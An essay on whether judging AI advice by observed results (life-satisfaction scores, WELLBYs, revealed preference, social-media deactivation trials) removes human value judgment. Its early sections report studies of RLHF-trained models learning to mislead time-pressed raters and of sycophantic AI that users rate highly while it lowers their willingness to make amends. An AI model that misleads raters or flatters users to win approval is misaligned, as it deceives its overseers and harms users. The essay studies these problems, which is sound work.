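# Whether observed consequences remove or merely postpone human value judgment

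## What it would mean for results to replace human judgment

Companies train AI assistants partly on human opinion. People mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. An outcome standard is instead a rule for judging an AI's choice by the results people later observe, such as whether a patient recovered or a borrower got out of debt. Its appeal is that a recovery does not depend on how convincing the doctor sounded. It is less clear whether someone must still judge how good or bad the results are. Philosophers and economists were arguing over that question long before AI, in debates about well-being, meaning what is ultimately good for a person.

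### Training on ratings

The technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. Next they collect preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to one prompt and asking which is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single number. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

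RLHF is now only one part of training a large model. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward correctness directly, without a rater. Ratings matter most when no such check exists, as in Lambert's example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Even on a factual question, the answer a rater prefers may be false, because the rater is only comparing it with the alternative shown.

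The rater problem is that an AI that learns this way inherits its raters' errors, especially where the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Some errors are habits, such as preferring long answers or answers that agree with the rater, and Lambert warns that such biases pass easily to the finished model. Others come from raters' limited knowledge. Raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, and may reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

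*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on tasks with known answers. Raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, they approved the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but its correctness barely changed. They also got worse at catching mistakes. In one version of the reading task, they approved 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it. The models were small by present standards and the raters were short of time, so the figures may not carry over to current systems. But the same mechanism can operate whenever wrong output can look right in the time raters have to check it.

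High ratings can also fail to match good results in personal advice, which has no answer key. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people that compared a flattering AI with a more candid one on quarrels between people. Participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. Those responses also made them less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% when they read about an invented dispute and by 10% when they discussed a real one of their own. The experiments measured intentions rather than actual apologies, but a developer who trained a model on those ratings would be training it to flatter.

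One remedy for flawed human judgment is to wait for results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so that approval doesn't indicate correctness. In most fields, according to the paper, later results correct such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed in an aether that carried light until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. The paper warns that waiting doesn't help where the first mistake could be a catastrophe, as with a dangerous AI that its makers wrongly believe to be safe. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of waiting for results to advice. It calls for AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being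 instead of the user's approval of the next reply, and suggests follow-ups days or weeks later to see whether people regret what they did or have moved closer to their goals.

### What waiting changes

Suppose an AI advises a worker to take a better-paid job far from family, and the worker takes it. Two years later, the worker earns 30% more and visits home twice a year instead of weekly. The worker rates their overall life satisfaction at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, the same as before the move.

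A rater who scored the advice on the day the AI gave it would have had to predict what would follow and also to value it. These are separate tasks. The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662 that Lambert quotes, already kept them apart: anyone deciding what to do must consider how good or bad a thing is, and also how likely it is to happen. In modern notation, the score of a piece of advice $a$ is

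$$S(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, V(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the advice, and $V(o)$ is how good that outcome would be. After two years nobody needs the probabilities for this worker. One outcome, $o^*$, has happened, somebody has found out what it is, and the sum shrinks to $V(o^*)$. The $V$ is still there.

A person who scores an answer may be predicting its consequences, finding out what they were, or judging how good they are. Waiting helps with prediction because the rater can observe the consequences instead. It also helps with observation, because after two years the rater can see the rent bills and homesickness that they could only have guessed at on the first day.

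The main difficulty with observation is telling whether advice caused the gain that followed it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial close to the worker's case, in which 2,302 people in Britain talked with the model GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group said they had followed the advice, and those who had followed it showed a larger gain in well-being than those who had not. But people in the hobby group who followed the chatbot's suggestions gained just as much, and on average the two groups ended up no different. Without the comparison group, the researchers could easily have credited the advice with a gain it did not cause.

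Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that long-run outcomes are difficult to trace to a model's behaviour because so much else is going on in a user's life. Nobody observed the two years that the worker would have spent at home. Sound advice also sometimes turns out badly, and a single case cannot separate bad luck from bad advice. These are all problems about facts, and larger samples and proper comparison groups reduce them but do not help to settle $V$.

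A developer who replaces ratings with results may remove, postpone or relocate the value judgment. The outcome standard *removes* the judgment if the facts lead to a verdict without anyone ever judging how good or bad those facts are. It *postpones* the judgment if somebody makes the same kind of judgment later, with the results in view, as when the worker, or a rater reading the worker's file, decides after two years whether the move was worth it. This kind of rating is called hindsight feedback. The standard *relocates* the judgment if it passes to another person or another task, as when a researcher decides which questionnaire to send out. A standard can both postpone and relocate the judgment.

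Relocating human judgment can eliminate many fresh valuations, which makes it easy to mistake for removing judgment altogether. A fresh valuation is a new human judgment of how good or bad something is, made for the case at hand rather than fixed beforehand. A researcher who picks one questionnaire for a million users may spare people a million fresh valuations, but that one choice then shapes a million verdicts, so a mistake in it would be repeated a million times. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar exchange in AI training generally, where replacing case-by-case targets with signals that developers can reuse or collect automatically makes supervision easier to scale and changes the source of error.

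### Where valuation can enter

An outcome standard has four places where a valuation can get in, and the worker's case has all of them.

Human judgment enters first in the choice of measure. Somebody decided to record income, visits and satisfaction, and not the worker's sleep or how the parents were coping. Luettgau and colleagues merged ten questionnaires, including scales for depression, anxiety and mood, into one well-being score by factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what a set of answers have in common. The method can show that the answers rise and fall together, but not that what they share is what makes a life go well. Cheng and colleagues count a lower willingness to apologise as a harm. That is reasonable for their invented disputes, which they took from an online forum where readers had already voted the person in the wrong, but it means the value judgment came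 from those readers. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this step. A developer can give the AI quicker feedback by training a model to predict early in a conversation how things will end, but they write that the long-term objective "still has to be specified upstream".

Answering the question may also involve a value judgment. The worker's income is recorded on a payslip, but the 7 exists only because the worker thought about their life and picked a number. People dispute whether picking it is a value judgment or closer to reporting a temperature.

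Someone also has to weigh different goods, and different people's interests, against each other. Here that means weighing thirty per cent more income against about fifty fewer visits a year, and the worker's gain against the parents' loss, which appears in none of the worker's figures. Denton and colleagues ask developers to make explicit whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values, and how the benefits and harms fall on different people. Developers can't get those answers from a follow-up survey, because the survey's design already depends on them.

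The last place where human judgment enters is the hardest to notice. Suppose everyone has agreed on the measure and the weights, and the worker has answered honestly. The score is 7 both before and after, so by the agreed standard, no harm was done. The worker's mother finds this absurd. Somebody now has to decide whether to accept the result or conclude that the measure has missed something. In easy cases nobody notices this step, because the result matches everyone's opinion.

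### What the job move shows by itself

Taken alone, the three figures show that the worker earns more, sees the family far less and gives the same answer as before to one question. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth is valuable only for what it leads to, so a raise alone does not show that anyone is better off. Fewer visits are a loss if the visits were worth having, which depends on the family. The score may still be 7 because neither change mattered much to the worker, or because both did and they cancelled out. It might also have fallen to 5, or risen to 9, had the worker stayed.

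To conclude from these facts that "the advice did no harm", one needs to know what would have happened otherwise, and one also needs a premise about value, for instance that only the worker's own satisfaction counts here. More data can supply the first but not the second, which is not a finding about the worker. Often the premise is so widely shared that nobody states it. If the AI had recommended a medicine that killed the patient, the outcome would seem to need no judge, because people settled long ago that such a death is bad. The job move is harder to judge because it involves goods that conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses nearly the same case, a highly paid job many miles from friends and family, to illustrate how people weigh one component of their well-being against another.

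That entry also sets out the three standard families of theory about what well-being is. The division goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Most philosophers still use it, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

On the first theory, hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. A hedonist would want to know how the two years felt from day to day, including the evenings alone in a new city, and none of the three figures measures that.

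Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The more careful versions give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or count only the desires that a well-informed person would have. On these theories, whether the move was a success depends on what the worker wanted. It may be a success despite some dull evenings if the worker wanted a career, but the raise counts for little if the worker wanted to be near ageing parents.

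According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If close family ties are on the list, their weakening counts against the move even when the worker does not miss them. A list theorist would ask what happened to those ties between visits and what the new job offered besides money.

Where the 7 belongs in this scheme is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychologists who measure contentment seem to assume some form of hedonism. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues instead that anyone who equates well-being with life satisfaction holds a desire theory, one about desires for one's life as a whole. On either view, the unchanged score answers the question about the worker's well-being only for someone who already accepts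 a theory on which that score is what matters.

Outcome data alone could not pick the theory either. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its users whatever experiences they think most valuable, without their knowing that they are on it. Such users would presumably report a 9 or a 10 on any questionnaire. Nozick still thought that plugging in would be a great mistake, because people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. A hedonist can reply that this intuition is unreliable. The two sides could agree on every observation and still disagree about the machine. The encyclopedia entry concludes that each of the three theories can ultimately rest only on reflective judgment, even where empirical evidence is relevant.

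## The view that life satisfaction can be measured like any other outcome

Choosing a theory of well-being takes reflection, but people may not have to repeat it for every result. A hospital that tries to bring fevers down has made the value judgment that a high temperature is bad for patients. Its nurses can then read a thermometer without debating whether 39.5 degrees is worse than 37. Supporters of life satisfaction as an outcome standard hope it can work the same way. A government or an AI company would decide, openly and in advance, to judge its choices by how satisfied people are with their lives. It would then survey people, compare the averages and act on the difference.

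This plan addresses most of the points where value judgments can enter. Somebody still has to choose the measure, but only once. Nobody at the company has to weigh the worker's extra income against fewer visits home, because the worker already did that in choosing a score of 7. The parents answer the same question about their own lives, and their scores are added to the worker's. A company that has committed in advance accepts the result even if the worker's mother finds it absurd, much as a doctor accepts a normal thermometer reading from a patient who feels hot.

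A person who rates their life satisfaction at 7 is giving an opinion, unlike a thermometer. Supporters can reply that the rater problem comes from a different opinion, the judgment of whether the AI's advice was good. The worker doesn't have to make that judgment or even remember the advice. They only rate their own life, and a researcher uses a comparison group to estimate how much the advice changed such ratings. Advice that merely sounded convincing would not score better unless the flattery itself made people more satisfied with life. Researchers can then treat a 7 as a measurement if there is evidence that the numbers track something real and mean much the same thing from one person to the next.

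### The questions and who asks them

The standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer with a whole number from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). The wording appears in *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a chapter of the guidelines for national statistical offices from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The OECD wants the answer to reflect a considered assessment rather than a passing mood.

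Psychologists often use a longer instrument, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements: that their life is close to ideal in most ways, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have so far got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it over again. The total ranges from 5 to 35. The last two statements cover a person's whole life so far, so a recent event, such as a piece of advice, can affect the answers less.

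The OECD recommends asking the life satisfaction question with two others, about how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have felt in the past week. All three take about a minute, and a survey with room for only one should ask about life satisfaction. That question should come near the start, and not straight after questions about health or household finances, which could affect the answer. Statisticians should report the average, the spread, and the share of people who answer 4 or below.

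Few OECD countries collected data on life satisfaction in 2013, when the OECD published the first edition of its measurement guidelines. By 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% asked about it in nationally representative household surveys, and more than 80% did so every year. Governments use the answers to follow trends, and some use them to supplement cost-benefit analyses.

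Life satisfaction is the leading measure partly because it is convenient. The short list in the 2013 edition also included questions about how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. In an annex to the new edition, the OECD (2025) explains that it dropped those questions from the list partly because one day's feelings give a reliable picture only in very large samples, though it still considers the questions valid. The OECD's well-being framework also includes health, safety, income and social connections, so a company that judged its AI by life satisfaction alone would be going well beyond the guidelines.

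### What the scores predict

Nobody can check a satisfaction score directly, as one can check a thermometer in boiling water, so Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, looked at what people did after giving their scores. They used surveys that had followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their job, partner, home and health. Kaiser and Oswald then checked who had changed jobs, separated, moved house or gone into hospital a year later.

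They compared predictions of these events based on the single satisfaction score with predictions based on a set of economic and social facts, including household income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The single score predicted better in 9 of the 12 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. It accounted for 9.1% of the variation in house moves in Germany, against 8.9% for the set of facts, and 4.4% of the variation in job changes in Britain, against 2.0%.

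Individuals were also more likely to leave after a year in which they scored below their own average, even after the researchers allowed for changes in income and family. In most cases, each point lower went with a roughly similar rise in the chance of leaving. This pattern would not appear if people picked numbers carelessly or meant something different by them every year.

The study is good evidence that people can put their feelings into numbers. It is less direct evidence about life satisfaction, because it tested satisfaction with particular parts of life, not life as a whole. It also relies on treating departures as signs of unhappiness. That is reasonable for people who quit a job, but less so for hospital stays, where, as Kaiser and Oswald acknowledge, a doctor or relative may have made the decision. The OECD considers wider research and economists' doubts about whether the steps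 between scores are equal, and concludes that the data carry information about outcomes that matter for policy.

### Comparing one person's 7 with another's

A score can predict what each person will do and still mean different things to different people. The philosopher Michael Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, lists four conditions that together make scores fully comparable. He likens the scale to a measuring stick:

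- The feeling itself comes in amounts, so that a stick for measuring it is possible at all.
- Every step on the scale stands for the same change in the feeling, which means the stick is straight.
- A person's 0 and 10 stand for the same levels from one year to the next, so the stick keeps its length.
- Different people's 0 and 10 stand for the same levels, so everybody's stick is equally long.

Not every comparison needs all four assumptions. Comparing the worker's 7 before the move with the 7 after it requires only that the worker used the scale the same way both times. In a randomised trial, people who use the scale unusually should end up in both groups in similar numbers. The trial can still go wrong if the treatment changes how people use the scale, as an AI might by giving its users a grander idea of what a 10 looks like.

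Plant expects the conditions to hold, at least roughly, because people who answer a question want others to understand them. He takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a cooperative activity. The survey does not define a 10 precisely, and respondents cannot consult one another, so each has to use the scale as they expect others to use it.

The economist Thomas Schelling posed a similar problem when he asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant thinks 0 and 10 have an equally obvious reading, as the lowest and highest levels that people actually reach. Equal steps are the obvious reading of the numbers in between, because people know such scales from measuring height and weight and could not guess which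 uneven spacing a stranger had in mind.

This argument shows how a sensible respondent would answer, but not whether real respondents answer that way. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, adds that people can pick up the convention without reasoning it out, as they do the meanings of words. In one study he reviews, people marked their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and their marks rose almost linearly with their measured height. In another, about 6,000 of 75,000 people gave contradictory answers about the past year, for instance by calling life better while reporting a lower score. Even if all of these people had changed how they used the scale, higher income would still have been associated with higher well-being, and unemployment with lower.

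Shared habits in using the scale are a greater worry than individual differences, which cancel out in a large sample if they are random. A larger sample does not help if people throughout a country rate generously. Researchers look for such habits by asking people in different countries to rate the same invented people, such as John, a 63-year-old widower with heart trouble and little money, whose children and grandchildren visit regularly. When researchers adjusted European countries' scores for how their people rated such cases, Denmark fell from first place to third, and the average country's score changed by about 0.2 on a five-point scale.

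That corresponds to about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Plant regards it as modest, and it is modest compared with the gap between the most and least satisfied countries, but a company that compared its Danish users with users elsewhere could easily mistake such a bias for an effect of its product. The test is itself uncertain. About 30% of Germans judged John satisfied with his life and about 20% judged him dissatisfied, but they may have disagreed about what matters in a life rather than about what the numbers mean.

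### Adding the points up

If scores are comparable, analysts can add them together. Their unit is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. If a product changes the score of person $i$ by $\Delta s_i$ points for $t_i$ years, its total effect is

$$W = \sum_i \Delta s_i \, t_i$$

Suppose one AI service raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by 0.1 for a year, and another raises that of 10 people by 2 points for a year:

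$$200 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 20 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 2 \times 1 = 20$$

Each service produces 20 WELLBYs. If they cost the same, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

Raising 10 people's life satisfaction from 3 to 5 adds as many points in total as raising 200 people's from 7 to 7.1. Treating these gains as equal assumes that the first change is exactly twenty times as large as the second for each person, and that scores mean the same thing in both groups. The smaller change is hard to observe in one person, since nobody can answer 7.1 on a scale of whole numbers. An average gain of 0.1 among 200 people might appear in the data as 20 people going up by one point and 180 giving the same answer as before. The survey cannot show whether everyone felt slightly better or a few people felt much better.

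Even if all of that holds, treating the two services as equal requires the value premise that a point is worth the same whoever gains it and however low they started. Plant notes in a footnote that whether two people's happiness rose by the same amount is a separate question from whether the two increases have the same value. Ten people who go from 3 to 5 have left the range that the OECD counts as low life satisfaction, whereas 200 people who go from 7 to 7.1 were never in it, and many people would help the ten first.

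This premise matters more when there are many users. A gain of 0.01 points for ten million people over a year comes to 100,000 WELLBYs, which would outweigh a loss of 2 points for 40,000 others over the same year. Supporters can also write extra weight for low scores into the formula in advance, but choosing how much weight to add is a second value judgment.

### A trial of AI advice

The British trial of personal advice from GPT-4o used this kind of standard to evaluate an AI system. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, combined 90 items into a single score that covered sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life as well as life satisfaction. They derived the formula from answers people gave before talking to the AI and applied it unchanged to the later answers, so nobody had to judge afresh whether a particular person was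 doing well.

The researchers randomly assigned the 2,302 participants to the hobby group or one of eight advice conditions. The advice conditions covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general advice, and whether the model was given the person's background and questionnaire answers. Everyone filled in the questionnaires before and right after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

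| Outcome | When | Advice conditions compared with hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | After 2–3 weeks | 75.6% against 59.5% |
| Said that the advice they followed made them feel better | After 2–3 weeks | No clear difference |
| Combined well-being score | Straight after the chat | Lower by 0.09 |
| Combined well-being score | After 2–3 weeks | No clear difference (lower by 0.02) |

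Access to personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who received advice with it were slightly better off at follow-up than those who received advice without it, but no better off than people who had talked about hobbies.

The AI's advice brought no measurable benefit in well-being scores over a chat about gardening or football. A developer who judged the AI by compliance would still have called the advice a success, because people acted on it far more often than on suggestions about hobbies and followed more than 60% of the high-stakes advice.

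Approval ratings would have misled the developer in a different way. On a five-point scale of how much better the advice made them feel, people who followed it rated it about one point higher than people who ignored it. The hobby group showed the same gap, so comparing the two groups was enough to correct the error without a well-being questionnaire.

The questionnaires revealed a dip straight after the conversation, which a rating collected weeks later would have missed. They also allowed a check for harm to individuals that an average might hide. In each condition, roughly 6 to 8% of people got markedly worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, and there was no sign that advice raised the rate.

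### What a null result and a dip leave open

The lack of a lasting difference is a narrow finding. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial did not compare either kind of conversation with none. The likely range for the difference at follow-up, from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, makes a large average effect improbable. But two or three weeks is a short time to change careers or repair a marriage. The combined score also captured only about 27% of the variation in people's answers, so advice could have improved someone's sleep, for instance, without noticeably changing the total.

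More data could settle those points and reduce the uncertainty about the dip. Luettgau and colleagues describe the advice as temporarily reducing well-being, but they also think that talking about hobbies temporarily raised it, so the advice group may only have missed that increase without any drop in its own well-being.

Suppose life satisfaction fell after people spent twenty minutes on a failing relationship. Doing so may be unpleasant and still worthwhile, but someone who judges strictly by life satisfaction need not discuss that. They subtract a small loss lasting a couple of weeks and add any later gain. Anyone who thinks the discomfort was worthwhile even without a later gain, because people ought to face their problems, is applying a different standard. Measuring life satisfaction is like reading a thermometer only as long as people are willing to leave such judgments out of the result.

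Other experiments suggest that questionnaires can detect lasting effects of AI when they ask about the problem the software is meant to treat. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports on people who had a single session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. A month later their distress had fallen by 9.84 points, against 7.26 in the control group, although only 173 people were still answering by then. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging among students with access to a well-being app.

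*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared relationship-seeking AI with AI that avoided relationships with its users. The relationship-seeking version slightly improved people's mood, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and after a month there was no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A developer who measured mood after the first few conversations would have reached a more favourable verdict than one who measured emotional and social health after a month.

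Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Relative to the control group, the two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Yet the researchers found no significant change in their emotional state or broader psychological well-being. Critics of the thermometer comparison argue that the real value judgment is the choice between such measures. From the same people's honest answers, a company would record a benefit of giving up AI if it had chosen in advance to measure loneliness, but no difference if it had chosen the broad score.

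## The view that people's behaviour shows what is good for them

A company could look at what workers do instead of choosing between questionnaires. Suppose the worker who moved for a better-paid job is still there after two years and has just turned down an offer back home. The worker has weighed the money against the family visits and acted on the result, so nobody has to interpret a questionnaire score of 7.

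One argument for relying on behaviour is practical. Companies already record who stays, who returns and who cancels, and people usually have to give something up to make a choice, but not to tick a box. Another argument is that relying on behaviour lets people run their own lives. Someone who lives for pleasure, someone who wants a career and someone who cares most about their parents will choose differently, and a company that goes by their choices can serve all of them without a theory of well-being.

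### From choosing a thing to keeping it

Economists call this approach revealed preference. When Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, economists explained purchases by their utility to the buyer, which nobody could observe. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. A shopper who buys basket $x$ when they could have afforded basket $y$ reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$. The theory requires that the same shopper not reveal a preference for $y$ over $x$ on another day. If the choices are also consistent across longer chains of comparisons, an economist can rank the baskets as though the shopper were maximising a single quantity.

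That ranking describes what the shopper does. Treating it as a ranking of what is good for the shopper requires further premises. In a 2016 article, the economist Douglas Bernheim lists three: that people are the best judges of their own well-being, that stable and coherent preferences govern their judgments, and that people choose in order to benefit themselves. Anyone who accepts these premises can judge whether a woman called Norma is better off with a salad than a sandwich by asking which she would choose. The premises include a value judgment, but an economist can make it once and apply it to every choice.

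Revealed preference has a weakness as an outcome standard, because people choose before they see the result. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma takes a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. A rater who picks the more convincing of two AI answers can go wrong in the same way.

Revealed satisfaction is satisfaction inferred from what people do after the event, such as staying, returning, paying again or quitting. In Norma's case, that means what she does after opening the box. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of this idea, the "Consumer Satisfaction Standard", on the website Econlib. It holds that a purchase made someone better off if they would make it again given the chance. *Reported Job Satisfaction* interprets even survey answers this way, as a worker's preference among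 the available jobs given what they have since learned. Designers of recommender systems, which pick a user's next video or article, can look at whether users come back. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) reports that earlier researchers used the chance of a return as a sign of long-term satisfaction.

The worker now knows what the new job is like, but not what two years at home would have been like. The worker may also be staying only because leaving is hard, for instance if the old job has gone. Revealed satisfaction should therefore work best where people can leave easily and have tried life without the product. Social media comes close to meeting both conditions. Anyone can close an account in minutes, and economists have paid thousands of people to try life without one.

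### A month without Facebook

Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The offers users then received did not depend on their answers, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The median price was $100 and the average was $180. Multiplying the average by 172 million American users gives $31 billion for four weeks. Economists would normally take this as Facebook's benefit to its users.

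The researchers then paid a random group of the users who had asked for less than $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of those users. More than 90% of the paid group stayed off. They gained about an hour a day, and spent more time with friends and family but also watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread), roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as individual therapy. Their knowledge of recent news was 0.19 standard deviations lower, and their political views were 0.16 standard deviations less polarised.

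These people now knew what a month without Facebook was like, so their later behaviour is a good test of revealed satisfaction. Several weeks afterwards they were using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group, and 5% still had their accounts closed nine weeks after the experiment ended. Yet the price they demanded for another four weeks away had fallen by at most 14%. Both results make sense if people wanted to use Facebook less but not give it up. Even so, a company would conclude that Facebook had been serving people badly if it tracked minutes of use, but well if it tracked prices.

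In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) puts the new price at about $86 and asks why anyone would demand that much for another good month. People may have started from their earlier figure and adjusted it only a little. They may not have noticed so small an improvement, or may have disliked being the odd one out. They may also have thought that news and contact with friends were worth some extra anxiety. The price is poor evidence of value if it mainly reflects the earlier figure, but the well-being score is an incomplete measure if people knowingly accepted more anxiety to keep in contact. Allcott and colleagues found it unclear whether to give priority to the survey answers or to the prices.

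The prices people give also depend heavily on how a researcher asks. Sunstein asked a random half of a national sample what they would pay to use various platforms and the other half what they would need to be paid to stop. The typical Facebook user in the first group would pay $5 a month, while the typical user in the second would demand $99. People usually want only about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Some may have answered low to protest the idea of a fee. Sunstein also suggests that many users would pay little because they regard social media as a waste of time, even though they choose to use it every day.

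A much larger experiment confirmed that leaving does people a little good. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave for $25 a week before the 2020 presidential election. About a quarter stayed off for six weeks and the rest for only one. On a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week group did better by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

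These gains are small. People who stopped using Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who stopped using Instagram spent all of it on other apps. A supporter of revealed satisfaction can reasonably say that three questions about mood don't measure much of what users get from a platform, and that users are better judges of it. However, neither experiment let users leave together with their friends.

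### When everyone else leaves too

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues offered that choice to more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked each student three questions about a four-week deactivation, with real money at stake. The averages for current users, which they also report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), were as follows.

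| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Demand $55 | Demand $47 |
| The student leaves after the other participants have been offered money to leave | Demand $39 | Demand $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The same students' answers make TikTok worth $55 to them or worse than nothing, depending on the alternative. Their answers do not conflict. Write $u(1, X)$ for how well off a student is when using TikTok while a share $X$ of the others use it, and $u(0, X)$ for how well off the same student is without it. The price for leaving alone measures

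$$u(1, X) - u(0, X)$$

and the value of having TikTok on campus at all is

$$u(1, X) - u(0, 0).$$

The two differ by $u(0, 0) - u(0, X)$, the cost of being left out. If we take the TikTok averages at face value, that cost is $55 + $24 = $79 over the four weeks. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they still used a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 40% of these users for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. The pattern did not appear for phone maps, which only 5% wanted to live without.

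The amounts are less certain than the pattern. According to a 2024 draft of the paper, only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The joint deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. The share of users who are trapped also depends on how it is measured. Judging by the prices they gave, 60% of TikTok users would be better off if everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%.

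Still, the result exposes a gap in revealed satisfaction that more of the usual data cannot fill. Staying, returning and paying again all reflect a choice between using a product and going without it while other people keep using it. TikTok's records would show loyal users because no user can choose to remove TikTok from the whole campus, so Bursztyn and colleagues had to create that choice and ask students about it. The records would also leave out students who never joined, most of whom would have paid to have the platform removed. In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25 product markets and found that harm to non-users is widespread and pushes people to adopt products.

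The right comparison depends partly on the decision. The $55 is relevant to whether one student should quit, and the $24 to whether the platform should exist. A company that measures its AI only by how many users return has chosen the $55 comparison, perhaps without noticing.

### Promises and habits

Even when people have the right alternative in view, they may choose it for reasons other than their own good. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in several works that choices reflect beliefs and commitments as well as welfare. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he retells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. When A protests, B asks which apple A would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has no reason to complain, because he got the small one.

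B's argument is sound if choices reveal welfare. But A would have taken the small apple out of good manners and been sorry to miss the large one. Sen calls this commitment, which means acting on a principle even when it leaves the person worse off. Hindsight corrects false beliefs, as when Norma opens the box, but people whose beliefs are correct can still choose what is worse for them out of commitment. The worker, for example, may be lonely in the distant city and fully informed, yet stay because of a promise to pay a sister's college fees.

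Some desire theories allow that staying is good for the worker after all, because keeping the promise is among the things the worker wants. But then nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own interests, because whatever they chose would count as being in their interest. Most people think that the worker is making a sacrifice and that it may be the right thing to do.

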